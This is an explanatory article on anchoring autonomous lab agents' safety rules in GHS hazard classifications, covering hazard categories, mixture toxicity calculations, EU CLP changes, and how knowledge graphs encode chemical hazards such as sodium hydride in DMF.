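# Chemical hazard classifications as the basis for safety rules in autonomous science agents

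## What does it mean to anchor a safety rule in a hazard classification?

A chemical hazard classification is a standard judgment about the harm a chemical can do to people, property or the environment, for example that a liquid catches fire easily or that a powder gives off flammable gas when it meets water. Regulators and suppliers produce these classifications for the people who ship, store and handle chemicals. AI systems now also plan chemistry experiments and direct laboratory machines to run them, so their operators need safety rules that a computer can apply without a chemist present. Hazard classifications are an obvious starting point for such rules because they already exist, they come as short codes, and many have official standing.

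### Agents and the laboratories they run

An autonomous science agent is an AI system that plans experiments and can have machines carry them out, with limited human approval of each step. Many current agents are large language models connected to search tools, databases and instruments. Such an agent may work in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots or automated instruments perform them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery that used each round of results to pick the next round of tests. By King's account, a machine that repeats a fixed procedure overnight is not a self-driving laboratory, because its measurements don't change what it does next.

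In a recent example from Toronto, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates the components of a sample and identifies them by mass (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*). The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems for making an organic dye, and experimental chemists reviewed the design. A researcher then approved limits for the campaign, including the measuring method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells on the plate that the agent could sample. Within those limits, the agent chose the order of measurements and which to repeat. It once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. When the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched execution on, the software blocked the request.

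Each of those limits is a number or an entry on a list, so a program can enforce it, for example by checking that the method is on the approved list. Such a check is only as reliable as the entry it uses. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. Because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, the change went directly into the record, outside the approval procedure. The software also cannot determine from these limits whether an oxidant is safe to combine with the starting material.

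### Why "do nothing dangerous" fails as a rule

People can follow vague safety rules fairly well because they rely on their training. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a chemist who recognises the early signs of a runaway reaction, in which the reaction's own heat speeds it up, and steps in. When an AI system makes the decisions, someone has to build that knowledge into the system. *Safe-SDL* calls this problem the "syntax-to-safety gap", in which a command can be valid in the robot's language and still release a toxic gas when the robot carries it out.

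A program cannot test a plan against the word "dangerous" because the word refers to no measurable quantity or list. It also blurs the distinction safety specialists make between hazard and risk. A hazard is what a substance, mixture or reaction is capable of doing, whatever the exposure. Risk is the chance and severity of harm from that hazard under given amounts, conditions and exposure. Dimethylformamide (DMF), a common laboratory solvent, can catch fire, and this hazard is the same in a cold, closed bottle as in an open dish on a hotplate next to a spark, but the risk is much higher in the dish. An operator could use a language model to judge, step by step, whether a plan is dangerous, but the model would have to interpret the same vague word, and there would be no external standard to check its answer against.

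*Safe-SDL* shows the form that a checkable rule has to take. It describes the laboratory at any moment as a state x, a long list of values such as temperatures, pressures and the whereabouts of materials, and it writes each safety limit as a function of that state which must not rise above zero:

c(x) ≤ 0

For a reactor that must stay below 80 °C, c(x) is the temperature minus 80. The framework allows for chemical compatibility limits of the same form. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a digital twin (a software replica of the laboratory) runs each plan before the robots do and rejects combinations of reagents that could react hazardously. Its limits include container volumes, stirring speeds and a matrix of which chemicals are compatible. The stirrer's manufacturer provides the stirring speed limit,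 but the entries in the compatibility matrix are harder to source.

### Tying the word to a record

The largest body of existing chemical hazard classifications follows the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), the United Nations' common scheme for sorting chemicals by hazard. It sets criteria for hazard classes, such as flammable liquids or acute toxicity, and divides most of them into categories by severity. Each category has a standard phrase with a code. For example, H225 means "Highly flammable liquid and vapour". UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training institute, stresses that the GHS is not a regulation. Countries write it into their own law, and the EU has adopted it with changes in its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging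 (CLP). The UN also keeps revising the GHS. ChemRadar's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) dates the eleventh edition to 12 September 2025.

Most laboratory workers encounter the GHS through the safety data sheet, the supplier's standard 16-section document on a chemical's hazards and handling. The *N,N-Dimethylformamide 99.9% GLR Safety Data Sheet* (2024), from the Spanish laboratory supplier Labbox, lists five hazard codes for DMF: flammability (H226), harm through skin contact (H312), harm through inhalation (H332), serious eye irritation (H319), and possible damage to fertility or an unborn child (H360).

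Software can use such codes more easily when they are organised in an ontology or a knowledge graph. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, written so that software can draw inferences. For example, if an ontology states that every self-reactive substance has a physical hazard, a program given the fact that compound A is self-reactive can apply every rule for physical hazards to A. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked statements, such as "DMF has hazard statement H226", and is often organised by an ontology.

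Anchoring a safety rule means tying an abstract word in it to recorded data, or to a test, that decides whether the word applies. To anchor "dangerous", one narrows it to a particular danger for which data are recorded, such as violent decomposition on heating. The GHS has a class for this danger, self-reactive substances, which are thermally unstable liquids or solids that can decompose with a strong release of heat even without oxygen from the air. "Do nothing dangerous" then becomes "do not heat anything classed as self-reactive above a set temperature". A program can list the substances in a planned step, look each one up and, if any is classed as self-reactive, compare the planned temperature with the limit.

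In the notation of *Safe-SDL*, one could write the rule as

c(x) = S × (T − T_max)

where T is the planned temperature, T_max the limit, and S is 1 if any substance in the vessel carries the class and 0 if none does. When S is 1, the step passes only if T is no higher than T_max. When S is 0, the whole expression is 0 and the step passes at any temperature. All the chemistry in the rule has gone into S, and S comes from a database.

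A laboratory also needs other protections. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that work on molecules, treats safety as a property of how software, hardware, materials, people and procedures interact. A lookup will not stop a robot arm from dropping a flask, for example. But if the value of S is wrong, this rule fails however well the rest of the system works.

### Sodium hydride in DMF

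Suppose an agent plans to make a compound that nobody has made before, as an intermediate in the synthesis of another product. It will use sodium hydride, a strong base, to remove a hydrogen ion from the starting molecule, with DMF as the solvent and heat to speed up the reaction.

Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) publishes the Japanese government's GHS classifications. Its entry for sodium hydride, from fiscal year 2008, places the compound in Category 1, the most severe, both for emitting flammable gases in contact with water (H260) and for skin corrosion. For self-reactivity, the entry is "Not classified (Not applicable)" because the molecule contains no chemical groups associated with explosive or self-reactive behaviour. NITE's entry for DMF gives the same self-reactivity classification and a flash point of 58 °C, the lowest temperature at which its vapour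 can ignite. S is therefore 0 for both substances, and the rule places no limit on how far the agent can heat the flask.

The plan raises three problems. Both starting chemicals have classifications, but the agent still has to work out what a few codes permit. It should clearly keep sodium hydride away from water, but it is much less clear what the DMF's H360 code, a warning about fertility, requires of a robot in a closed cabinet.

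A hazard can also come from combining chemicals. Sheng and Yang point out in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents* that chemists have reported since the 1960s that sodium hydride is unstable in DMF, yet neither chemical's hazard class includes this danger. The GHS has no obvious place for it either. The system does classify mixtures, but according to UNITAR it defines a mixture as two or more substances "in which they do not react", and sodium hydride and DMF react with each other.

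The lookup finds no record of the intermediate, so S stays at 0. The rule therefore makes no distinction between a compound that nobody has ever handled and one that a government office has examined and cleared.

### What a blank can mean

Suppose a guest with a nut allergy asks whether a cake contains nuts. The host may say that it does, that it doesn't because they baked it themselves, or that nobody knows because a neighbour brought it. If the cake has no warning card, it could be free of nuts or nobody may know, and the guest can eat it safely only in the first case.

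A substance's assessment status for a given hazard has the same three possibilities: classified, assessed and not classified, or not assessed. The everyday word "unclassified" covers the last two. An older NITE record for DMF contains both. It lists skin irritation as "Not classified" because animal tests had produced no irritation, and the toxicity of inhaled dusts and mists as "Classification not possible" because there were no data.

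Some European records also give the reason a substance has not been classified for a particular hazard. ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, an entry in the European Chemicals Agency's inventory for a substance with no public name, has a column for the "reason for no classification". The column lists "data conclusive but not sufficient for classification" for explosives, "data lacking" for carcinogenicity, and "hazard class not assessed" for corrosion of metals. The Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *What must be notified in accordance with Art. 40 (1) CLP?* (2018) explains that, under Article 40(1) of the EU's CLP Regulation, a company that classifies a substance for some hazards but not others must state whether the data for the others were missing, inconclusive, or conclusive and below the threshold.

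Official wording therefore has more than three values, and someone has to sort them. It is sensible to sort them by whether anyone reached a conclusion. "Data lacking", "classification not possible" and inconclusive data then belong with "not assessed", even though an official did review the substance. Sodium hydride shows why. Its Japanese record has "Classification not possible" under flammable solids, for lack of data, but a note beside that entry cites a handbook that describes the substance as a flammable solid. A program that treated the entry as a finding of no hazard would contradict the note.

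The rule about self-reactive substances loses the distinction the moment it turns the record into a 1 or a 0. One could give S a third value for "not assessed". The program would then know that it does not know, and somebody would still have to decide what it should do about that. (Logicians have names for the two ways of reading a gap: a closed-world program takes what is not recorded as false, an open-world program as unknown.)

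### Completeness and precision

A classification must be both complete and precise to anchor a safety rule. It is complete if it covers what the agent will actually encounter, and precise if it determines what the agent may do in each case. A classification can meet one requirement without the other. A list of ten banned explosives is precise but far from complete, while "treat every chemical with care" covers every chemical but doesn't specify what the agent may do with any of them.

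Covering every substance is harder for an agent's rules than for a warehouse's. A warehouse stocks products whose suppliers write data sheets, but an agent that does synthesis routinely makes new compounds, so it will keep producing substances nobody has assessed. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues for putting safety first because these laboratories are taking on a wider range of chemistry, with possible accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. The GHS does not oblige anyone to fill the gaps, since according to UNITAR it does not require testing, and classifiers work from existing data.

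Some hazard classes are precise enough to support a rule that software can apply directly. H260 on sodium hydride, for example, supports this one: reject any step that brings the substance into contact with water. The self-reactive class is less precise. Its members range from Type A, which can detonate in its package, to Type G, which shows no effect when heated under confinement, so a single limit for the whole class will be either too lax for Type A or needlessly strict for Type G. The class also excludes any substance that releases less than 300 joules per gram on decomposing, or that starts to run away in a 50-kilogram package only above 75 °C. The temperature criterion suits shipping, but 50 kilograms of material retains heat far better than a few millilitres in a vial, so an agent working with the vial still needs a value for T_max.

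## How do official classifications decide that a chemical is hazardous?

The criteria for self-reactive substances, 300 joules per gram and 75 °C in a 50-kilogram package, are typical of how the GHS treats physical hazards. A tester runs an agreed test and compares the result with published thresholds to find the class and category. Classifying health hazards usually takes more judgement. In both cases, an agent that looks up a hazard code gets only the final classification, so its operators need to know what that classification establishes and what it leaves uncertain.

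### Classes, categories and codes

The tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) has 17 chapters of criteria for physical hazards, ten for health hazards and two for environmental hazards. The physical hazards include explosives, flammable liquids, oxidisers and substances that catch fire in air. The health hazards include acute toxicity, skin corrosion, cancer and damage to fertility. The environmental hazards are harm to aquatic life and to the ozone layer. ChemRadar lists the new concept of global warming potential among the key changes in the eleventh edition. CIRS Group, a compliance consultancy, reports that a UN session in July 2026 produced draft amendments for a twelfth edition, some of them about the scope of the explosives class.

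The first digit of an H-code is 2 for physical hazards, 3 for health hazards and 4 for environmental hazards. One code can cover several hazard categories. Categories 1 and 2 for acute oral toxicity share the statement "Fatal if swallowed" (H300). Self-reactive Types C, D, E and F share "Heating may cause a fire" (H242), and Type G has no label statement. A program that stores only H-codes therefore cannot distinguish Type C from Type F, and would need the type from the full record to apply a temperature limit that varies by type.

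### Where the evidence comes from

Under the United Nations text, the classifier finds the relevant data on a substance, reviews them, and compares them with the criteria to decide whether the substance is hazardous and to what degree. None of these steps involves testing, although some national laws, such as those on pesticides, require it. Under the text, classifiers should also accept data from older schemes, partly to reduce animal testing.

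For physical hazards, the criteria refer to named test methods. A liquid can't get a flammability category until someone has measured, calculated or looked up its flash point, and the UN guidance recommends a test where the data are missing. For health hazards, the criteria accept any validated and scientifically sound method. The classifier often has to weigh human case reports, animal studies and data on related substances together, and competent people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One well-conducted positive study may be enough to justify a classification.

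In the UN's flow chart for acute toxicity, a substance whose data fall outside the criteria is labelled "Not classified", and one without data is labelled "Classification not possible". NITE's records for DMF use the same two phrases. The chart for flammable liquids includes "Not classified" but not "Classification not possible", because it starts after the flash point and boiling point are known. A database built only from that chart's outcomes therefore has no way to record an untested liquid.

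### The cut-offs for flammable liquids

A flammable liquid, for GHS purposes, has a flash point of 93 °C or below. Two measurements sort these liquids into four categories:

| Category | Flash point | Initial boiling point | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 23 °C | 35 °C or below | Extremely flammable liquid and vapour (H224) |
| 2 | Below 23 °C | Above 35 °C | Highly flammable liquid and vapour (H225) |
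| 3 | 23 °C to 60 °C | Any | Flammable liquid and vapour (H226) |
| 4 | Above 60 °C, up to 93 °C | Any | Combustible liquid (H227) |

DMF has a flash point of 58 °C, so it belongs in Category 3, which matches the H226 code on Labbox's data sheet. If its flash point were three degrees higher, it would be in Category 4.

The apparatus used to measure a flash point can shift the reading enough to change a liquid's hazard category. Laboratories use either a closed cup or an open cup, and open cups generally give higher readings. The UN guidance therefore subtracts 5.6 °C from an open-cup result before comparing it with the category limits. An open-cup reading of 64 °C becomes 58.4 °C, which puts the liquid in Category 3. Software that takes "64 °C" from a data sheet without noting the method would put the same liquid in Category 4.

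### The cut-offs for acute oral toxicity

Acute toxicity means death or other serious harm after a single or short exposure by mouth, through the skin or by breathing. The usual measure of toxicity by mouth is the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. Classifiers use the LD50 as the acute toxicity estimate (ATE) if it is known, and derive the ATE from other evidence if it isn't. Substances with a lower ATE are more toxic.

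| Category | ATE by mouth (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or below | Danger | Fatal if swallowed (H300) |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed (H300) |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed (H301) |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed (H302) |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed (H303) |

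Category 5 is for substances of fairly low toxicity that may still endanger vulnerable people. The UN text discourages animal tests in that range.

A substance with an ATE of 299 mg/kg is in Category 3, and its label has a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed". A substance with an ATE of 301 mg/kg is in Category 4, and its label has an exclamation mark, "Warning" and "Harmful if swallowed". The two ATEs differ by less than 1%, a very small gap for a quantity estimated from a limited number of animals. Where results exist for several species, the classifier also has to choose the most appropriate result, and a different choice could move either substance into the other category. The substance at 301 mg/kg shares Category 4 with one at 2,000 mg/kg, although the second substance's lethal dose is more than six times as large.

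An agent with the rule "never open a container of anything toxic if swallowed outside the fume hood" would stop for the substance at 299 and carry on with the one at 301. Any numerical limit separates some nearly identical values, which does little harm if the agent's operators know about it. Discarding the number and keeping only the category is a bigger problem, as the calculation for mixtures shows.

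### Mixtures

If someone has tested a mixture as a whole, its classification normally rests on that test. Otherwise the classifier looks for a similar tested mixture and applies what the UN text calls bridging principles. Under the dilution principle, for instance, a tested mixture can keep its category after someone adds a diluent no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient. Only when bridging fails does the classifier calculate the toxicity from the ingredients. For acute toxicity the formula is

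100 / ATE_mix = Σ (C_i / ATE_i)

where C_i is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture and ATE_i is its acute toxicity estimate. Each ingredient contributes in proportion to its amount and in inverse proportion to its ATE. Water and other ingredients known to be non-toxic contribute nothing.

Sometimes the classifier knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE. The UN text gives a substitute value for each category, set towards the severe end of the range. For swallowing, it is 100 mg/kg for Category 3 and 500 mg/kg for Category 4. Suppose the substances at 299 and 301 mg/kg are used to make two separate solutions, each 10% substance in water. The actual ATEs give 2,990 and 3,010 mg/kg for the solutions, which puts both in Category 5. The substitute values give 1,000 and 5,000 mg/kg, so the first solution moves to the more severe Category 4 while the second stays in Category 5, even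 though the ingredients' ATEs differ by only 2 mg/kg.

Another difficulty arises when the toxicity of part of the mixture is unknown. Suppose a mixture is 22.5% an ingredient with an ATE of 500 mg/kg, 57.5% material known to be non-toxic and 20% material of unknown toxicity. The plain formula has one term on the right, 22.5/500, or 0.045. Dividing 100 by 0.045 gives an ATE of about 2,222 mg/kg, which is Category 5.

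The plain formula counts the unknown 20% as if it were water. To avoid this, the UN text requires a correction whenever ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of the mixture:

(100 − C_unknown) / ATE_mix = Σ (C_i / ATE_i)

Here the left-hand numerator falls from 100 to 80, and 80 divided by 0.045 gives about 1,778 mg/kg, which moves the mixture into Category 4, "Harmful if swallowed". EU law contains the same correction (REACH Online, *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic*).

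The correction has the same effect as removing the unknown material and scaling the rest up to 100%. It therefore assigns the unknown part the average toxicity of the known part, here 1,778 mg/kg. This is more cautious than counting the unknown part as harmless, but it is still a guess, unsupported by any information about the unknown material.

How good this guess is depends on the true ATE of the unknown 20%. The corrected category, Category 4, would be right for any value from about 69 to 4,000 mg/kg. Above 4,000 mg/kg, the mixture would belong in Category 5 after all. But if the value were 5 mg/kg, the mixture's ATE would be about 25 mg/kg, and the label should read "Fatal if swallowed".

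The calculation makes no correction for ingredients of unknown toxicity when they total 10% or less of a mixture. Suppose an agent dissolves a new compound in water at 10%, and the compound's true acute toxicity estimate (ATE) is 5 mg/kg. The solution's true ATE is then 50 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 2. But a classifier who has toxicity data only for the water assigns no toxicity category. This would be routine for an agent that makes new compounds and handles them in dilute solution.

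Under the UN text, when an ingredient without usable data makes up 1% or more of a mixture, the classification should come with a statement of what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity. National authorities decide whether the statement goes on the label, the safety data sheet or both. An agent's software should store that percentage along with the category, because two Category 4 mixtures may differ greatly in how much of their content has been tested.

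### Countries adopt the GHS in parts

The United Nations text treats each hazard class, and each category within a class, as a building block that an authority may choose whether to adopt. An authority may not change the cut-offs of the categories it adopts. If it adopts one category, it must also adopt the more severe ones in that class, so the categories it leaves out are the mildest, apart from a few stand-alone categories.

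The EU has adopted almost all of the GHS categories, according to *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision* (Annys, 2025), a presentation from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Those it left out include Category 5 for acute toxicity and Category 4 for flammable liquids. A liquid with a flash point of 61 °C is therefore a "combustible liquid" under the full GHS but has no flammability class in the EU. Whether the mixture in the example has an acute oral toxicity class in the EU depends on the choice between the plain and corrected formulas.

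This affects how software should interpret "not classified". For acute oral toxicity, a European finding of "not classified" can mean any ATE above 2,000 mg/kg. Under a law with all five categories, it would normally mean an ATE above 5,000 mg/kg. If records from the two systems were merged without noting their origin, the merged data would not show which meaning applies.

Coverage also varies by sector. Transport rules have concentrated on physical hazards and acute health effects, because people who ship chemicals are rarely exposed long enough to develop chronic disease. The rules may also treat some liquids with flash points above 35 °C and up to 60 °C as non-flammable if the liquids do not keep burning in a standard test. A shipping classification is therefore a poor guide to the effects of working with a chemical every day. Adoption is also still incomplete worldwide. The Global Framework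 on Chemicals, a 2023 international agreement, calls for every government to implement the GHS by 2030, according to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025).

### Harmonised classification and self-classification

In the EU, either a supplier or the authorities can classify a chemical, and a classification by the authorities is called harmonised. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee gives an opinion on a proposal, and the European Commission then adds the result to an annex of the CLP Regulation, which makes it binding on every supplier of the substance. The procedure focuses on the hazards of most concern to health, which Annys lists as cancer, genetic mutation, reproductive toxicity and allergic sensitisation of the airways. Including other hazards requires a specific justification. Active ingredients of pesticides and biocides normally go through the procedure too.

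All other classifications are self-classifications, which suppliers make by comparing the available data with the criteria. The supplier then notifies ECHA, which publishes the classification in its inventory. A single data sheet can include both kinds. For example, DMF's H360 code is for reproductive toxicity, which the EU normally harmonises, while its H226 code is for flammability, which the EU usually leaves to suppliers. The two codes appear in the same format, although a committee may have examined the evidence for H360 and a single company the evidence for H226.

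Suppliers sometimes classify the same substance differently. Under the revised CLP rules, a supplier whose classification differs from the most severe one in the inventory must give a reason, which ECHA will publish. These reasons would help an agent's operators choose between conflicting entries. For example, if the reason is that the supplier's product is a purer grade, operators can check the grade on their own bottle.

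Harmonised classifications also change, and the Commission issues updates in numbered batches. SDS Manager's *EU CLP Regulation 2026*, a guide from a company that sells data sheet software, gives 1 May 2026 as the date for the 22nd batch and 1 February 2027 for the 23rd. The United Kingdom keeps its own list, and neither batch automatically applies there. An agent's database needs a date and a jurisdiction for each entry, or its operators can't tell which law a code came from.

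### The new EU hazard classes

The EU has also added its own hazard classes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) covers endocrine disruption, meaning harmful interference with the hormone system, and two groups of substances that break down very slowly in the environment.

To count as an endocrine disruptor, a substance has to show hormonal activity and an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring, with a biologically plausible link between the two. Effects on people and on the environment have separate classes, each with a Category 1 for known or presumed disruptors and a Category 2 for suspected ones. These categories rank the strength of the evidence, whereas those for acute toxicity rank how toxic the substance is. A safety rule that treats every Category 1 substance as more dangerous than every Category 2 substance would confuse the two scales.

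One of the environmental groups covers substances that persist and build up in living things. A substance is persistent if, for example, half of it takes more than 40 days to break down in fresh water. It is bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic species is more than 2,000 times that in the surrounding water. A substance that meets both criteria and is also toxic belongs to the group. So does one that exceeds stricter limits, such as 60 days in water and a factor of 5,000, even if no one has shown it to be toxic. The other group covers persistent substances that are also mobile, meaning that they bind weakly to soil, can reach drinking water and often pass through treatment plants.

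The new classes have codes that begin with EUH, such as EUH380, "May cause endocrine disruption in humans". They have no pictograms because the rules are purely European, according to *Addition of New Hazard Classes to the CLP Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health. BAuA adds that a UN working group began discussing in January 2023 whether the GHS should include these hazards.

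The new classes became compulsory on 1 May 2025 for substances new to the market and on 1 November 2026 for substances already on sale. For mixtures, the dates are 1 May 2026 for new ones and 1 May 2028 for those already on sale. MSDS-Europe's *The CLP trap for mixture manufacturers in 2026* warned about the period between May and November 2026, when a company had to classify a new mixture under the new classes but its suppliers did not yet have to classify older ingredients under them.

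The recently reported delays to CLP concern a different amendment, the revised regulation of 2024. The European Commission proposed postponing several of its provisions, including those on label formats, advertising and distance sales. Members of the European Parliament voted to apply most of the revised regulation from 1 January 2028, and a provisional deal in 2026 moved that date to 1 January 2030, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products*. The first postponement did not change the dates for the new hazard classes, according to SDS Manager.

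If a solvent had been on sale for decades and met the criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation, its supplier did not have to give it a class for either property until 1 November 2026. The new requirement did not depend on new tests, and the Commission copied the criteria from an existing EU chemicals law. A blank in an older record may therefore mean only that the class didn't exist when someone wrote it. A program can detect this only if it is given the version of the rules the classifier used, and it should then read the blank as "not assessed".

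### The NFPA instability rating

Safety data sheets and chemical databases, especially American ones, often also include an instability rating from 0 to 4, defined by the US National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 704. The rating appears in the yellow field of the coloured diamond on tanks and laboratory doors, which lets firefighters quickly see what hazards are inside. A material rated 0 is normally stable, even in a fire. One rated 1 is normally stable but can become unstable at high temperature and pressure, and one rated 2 undergoes violent chemical change under those conditions. A material rated 3 can detonate or decompose explosively after a strong initiating shock or when heated in confinement, and one rated 4 can do so at ordinary temperature and pressure.

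The scale runs in the opposite direction to the GHS, where Category 1 is the most severe, so a program that reads both must not treat the numbers as interchangeable. The rating describes the material mainly on its own. A separate symbol, a W with a line through it, marks dangerous reactions with water, but the number does not cover reactions with most other chemicals that might be in the same flask. Serious accidents have involved materials with low ratings.

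### What the GHS leaves out

The United Nations text gives a simple formula for the difference between hazard and risk:

hazard × exposure = risk

Classification deals only with hazard. A substance with an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) of 299 mg/kg has the same code in a 5-milligram sample as in a 200-litre drum. By a crude scaling from rats to a 70-kilogram person, 299 mg/kg is about 21 grams, thousands of times the amount in the small sample. Because the code doesn't include the amount, a rule that depends on dose has to take the amount from the agent's plan.

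A few physical hazard classes do take scale into account, but at warehouse scale. Self-heating substances react slowly with air and can ignite when kilograms of them are stored long enough, for hours or days, for heat to build up. Suppose a powder self-heats dangerously as a 100-millimetre cube at 140 °C, but not as a 25-millimetre cube at that temperature, nor as the larger cube at 120 °C. It is a Category 2 self-heating substance in a package of more than 3 cubic metres, but has no self-heating class in a smaller one. The classification is not meant to predict what happens to 10 grams of the powder on a hotplate.

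Classifications also leave out process conditions. A liquid with a flash point of 95 °C is outside the flammable liquids class, but an agent that heats it to 120 °C in an open vessel will produce vapour that a spark can ignite. Physical form can matter as much as temperature. The UN text requires a new test for a solid if the supplier changes its form in a way likely to alter the result. A robot that grinds coarse crystals into a fine powder may be making such a change, but the code in the database will still be based on the coarse crystals.

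For a chemist, the largest omission is reactions. The GHS has classes for some common ones, including substances that ignite in air, give off flammable gas with water or corrode metals, and oxidisers that can make other materials burn. It has no class for most other pairs of chemicals, such as sodium hydride and DMF. The UN text bases classification on a stable product, and any new product formed by a reaction during manufacture needs its own evaluation. No code describes the heat or gas that such a reaction may produce while it is running.

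## How are chemical hazards written so that software can reason with them?

No H-code covers the heat and gas that sodium hydride can produce in DMF, but a chemist can still describe that hazard in a form software can use. Knowledge graphs use three-part statements called triples, such as "DMF – has hazard statement – H226".

Anyone who builds such a graph has to decide how to represent a hazard. It can be a plain label on a substance, a disposition (a tendency that appears only under certain conditions), or a relation between several substances, an amount and a temperature. This choice limits every later rule, because a program can't test a temperature that the graph can't store.

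### A label on a substance

With labels, the record for the planned reaction might contain these statements:

- sodium hydride – has hazard statement – H260
- DMF – has hazard statement – H226
- intermediate – is a – compound

A program can look up a label in one step, and regulators already publish hazards as labels. *Usage and applications of Semantic Web techniques and technologies* describes an early project to turn the annexes of the EU's CLP Regulation, a single very large PDF, into a vocabulary for software.

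OntoSpecies, from the University of Cambridge and its research centre in Singapore, also uses labels. It is the chemistry core of The World Avatar, the group's attempt to build a digital copy of the real world as a knowledge graph. *A chemical species ontology for data integration and knowledge discovery* (Pascazio, Rihm and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that fills OntoSpecies with data from PubChem, a public chemistry database that collects records from many sources. By April 2023 OntoSpecies held more than 35,000 chemical species, while PubChem had more than 60 million structures. The *OntoSpecies* entry in Semantic Farm, an online registry of ontologies, lists an open licence but no contact person to whom a laboratory could report a wrong hazard code.

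The same group used the graph to track explosive precursors in their Singapore laboratory. In *The Digital Lab Manager*, Rihm, Tan and colleagues (2024) fixed radio tags to the bottles and mounted an antenna outside the storage cabinet, so that the software alerts the laboratory manager if a bottle stays out too long. The example record is for potassium nitrate, an oxidiser and the main ingredient of gunpowder, but the hazard statement in the record is H315, "Causes skin irritation". A person had already decided which bottles needed tags, and an agent deciding from H315 alone would not have tagged the potassium nitrate.

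*SHACL-SKOS based Knowledge Representation of Material Safety Data Sheet (SDS)* (Lu, Pham and colleagues at Purdue University and the drug company Merck, 2025) combines two web standards to apply labels to safety data sheets. SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System) holds the vocabulary, such as the list of GHS categories. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) holds templates, called shapes, that specify the fields a record must have. Keeping the vocabulary separate from the shapes lets one shape work with several vocabularies, which helps because data sheets in circulation follow different editions and national versions of the rules.

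Merck's internal tool, Crucible, uses this model to read data sheets and write a combined cover sheet for a shipment, a job that used to take hours and now takes minutes. The vocabularies and shapes are not part of any public ontology, so another laboratory would have to build its own.

SHACL can also store rules that add new labels. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a mixture is labeled a Category 2A eye irritant if it contains more than 10% of an ingredient in that category. The UN criteria add up the concentrations of irritant ingredients, so a rule that checks ingredients one at a time would miss a mixture that contains two of them at 6% each.

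Labels cannot handle the hazard of sodium hydride in DMF well. Marking DMF as explosive would make the agent's rules block one of the most common solvents in organic chemistry in every experiment, but without that label, the rules would allow a plan that combines DMF with sodium hydride.

### A disposition

A wine glass is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard. Fragility is a disposition, which the glass has all the time and which shows only when somebody drops it. Many physical hazards are like this, and a graph can record them with a trigger and an outcome:

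- sodium hydride – has disposition – D1
- D1 – has trigger – contact with water
- D1 – has outcome – release of hydrogen
- sodium hydride – has disposition – D2
- D2 – has trigger – heating in DMF
- D2 – has outcome – runaway decomposition

A program can now match D2's trigger against the steps in the plan and stop the agent, but only if it checks the record for sodium hydride. DMF's own record still lacks this hazard unless someone adds a corresponding entry there, because the tendency belongs to the pair of chemicals. The trigger also specifies "heating" without a temperature, and nothing in the record distinguishes a milligram from a kilogram.

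ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) is a dictionary of molecules that curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute maintain by hand. Biologists and chemists use it widely, and OntoSpecies takes its chemical classes from it. Its treatment of hazards falls between a label and a disposition. The *explosive* entry describes a disposition, defining an explosive as a substance "capable of undergoing rapid and highly exothermic decomposition", but the database records "explosive" only as a role that a compound has or lacks, without recording what triggers the decomposition.

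Twenty-seven compounds have the role "explosive" in ChEBI. They include TNT, nitroglycerin and hydrogen peroxide, which is listed without a concentration, although the 3% solution sold in pharmacies will not explode. Two forms of dinitrotoluene have the role, but 2,4-dinitrotoluene, the most common form and an ingredient of propellants, does not. ChEBI classifies "explosive" as a chemical role but places "carcinogenic agent" in another branch, among roles that concern the causes of disease, so a program that collected hazards only from the chemical roles would miss the carcinogens.

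### A relation among several things

A triple connects only two things, so a hazard that involves five needs an extra item to hold them together:

- situation 1 – includes – sodium hydride
- situation 1 – includes – DMF
- situation 1 – has amount – more than a stated mass
- situation 1 – has temperature – above the measured onset
- situation 1 – has outcome – runaway decomposition

Two divisions of the American Chemical Society, one for health and safety and one for chemical information, have worked towards a safety ontology of this kind. Chemistry International's *Meeting the Google Expectation for Chemical Safety Information* (2015) describes a meeting of 25 of the society's safety officers, librarians and educators at Cornell University in the winter of 2014. In *Organizing Chemical Information to Support Lab Safety*, Stuart explains that the project is needed because the GHS assumes clearly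 identified chemicals in well-defined uses, while in a laboratory the concentrations, quantities and even identities of the materials change as the work proceeds. Stuart cites an explosion at Texas Tech University, which showed that judging an explosion hazard requires knowing the quantity of a chemical, as well as its name and past experience with it.

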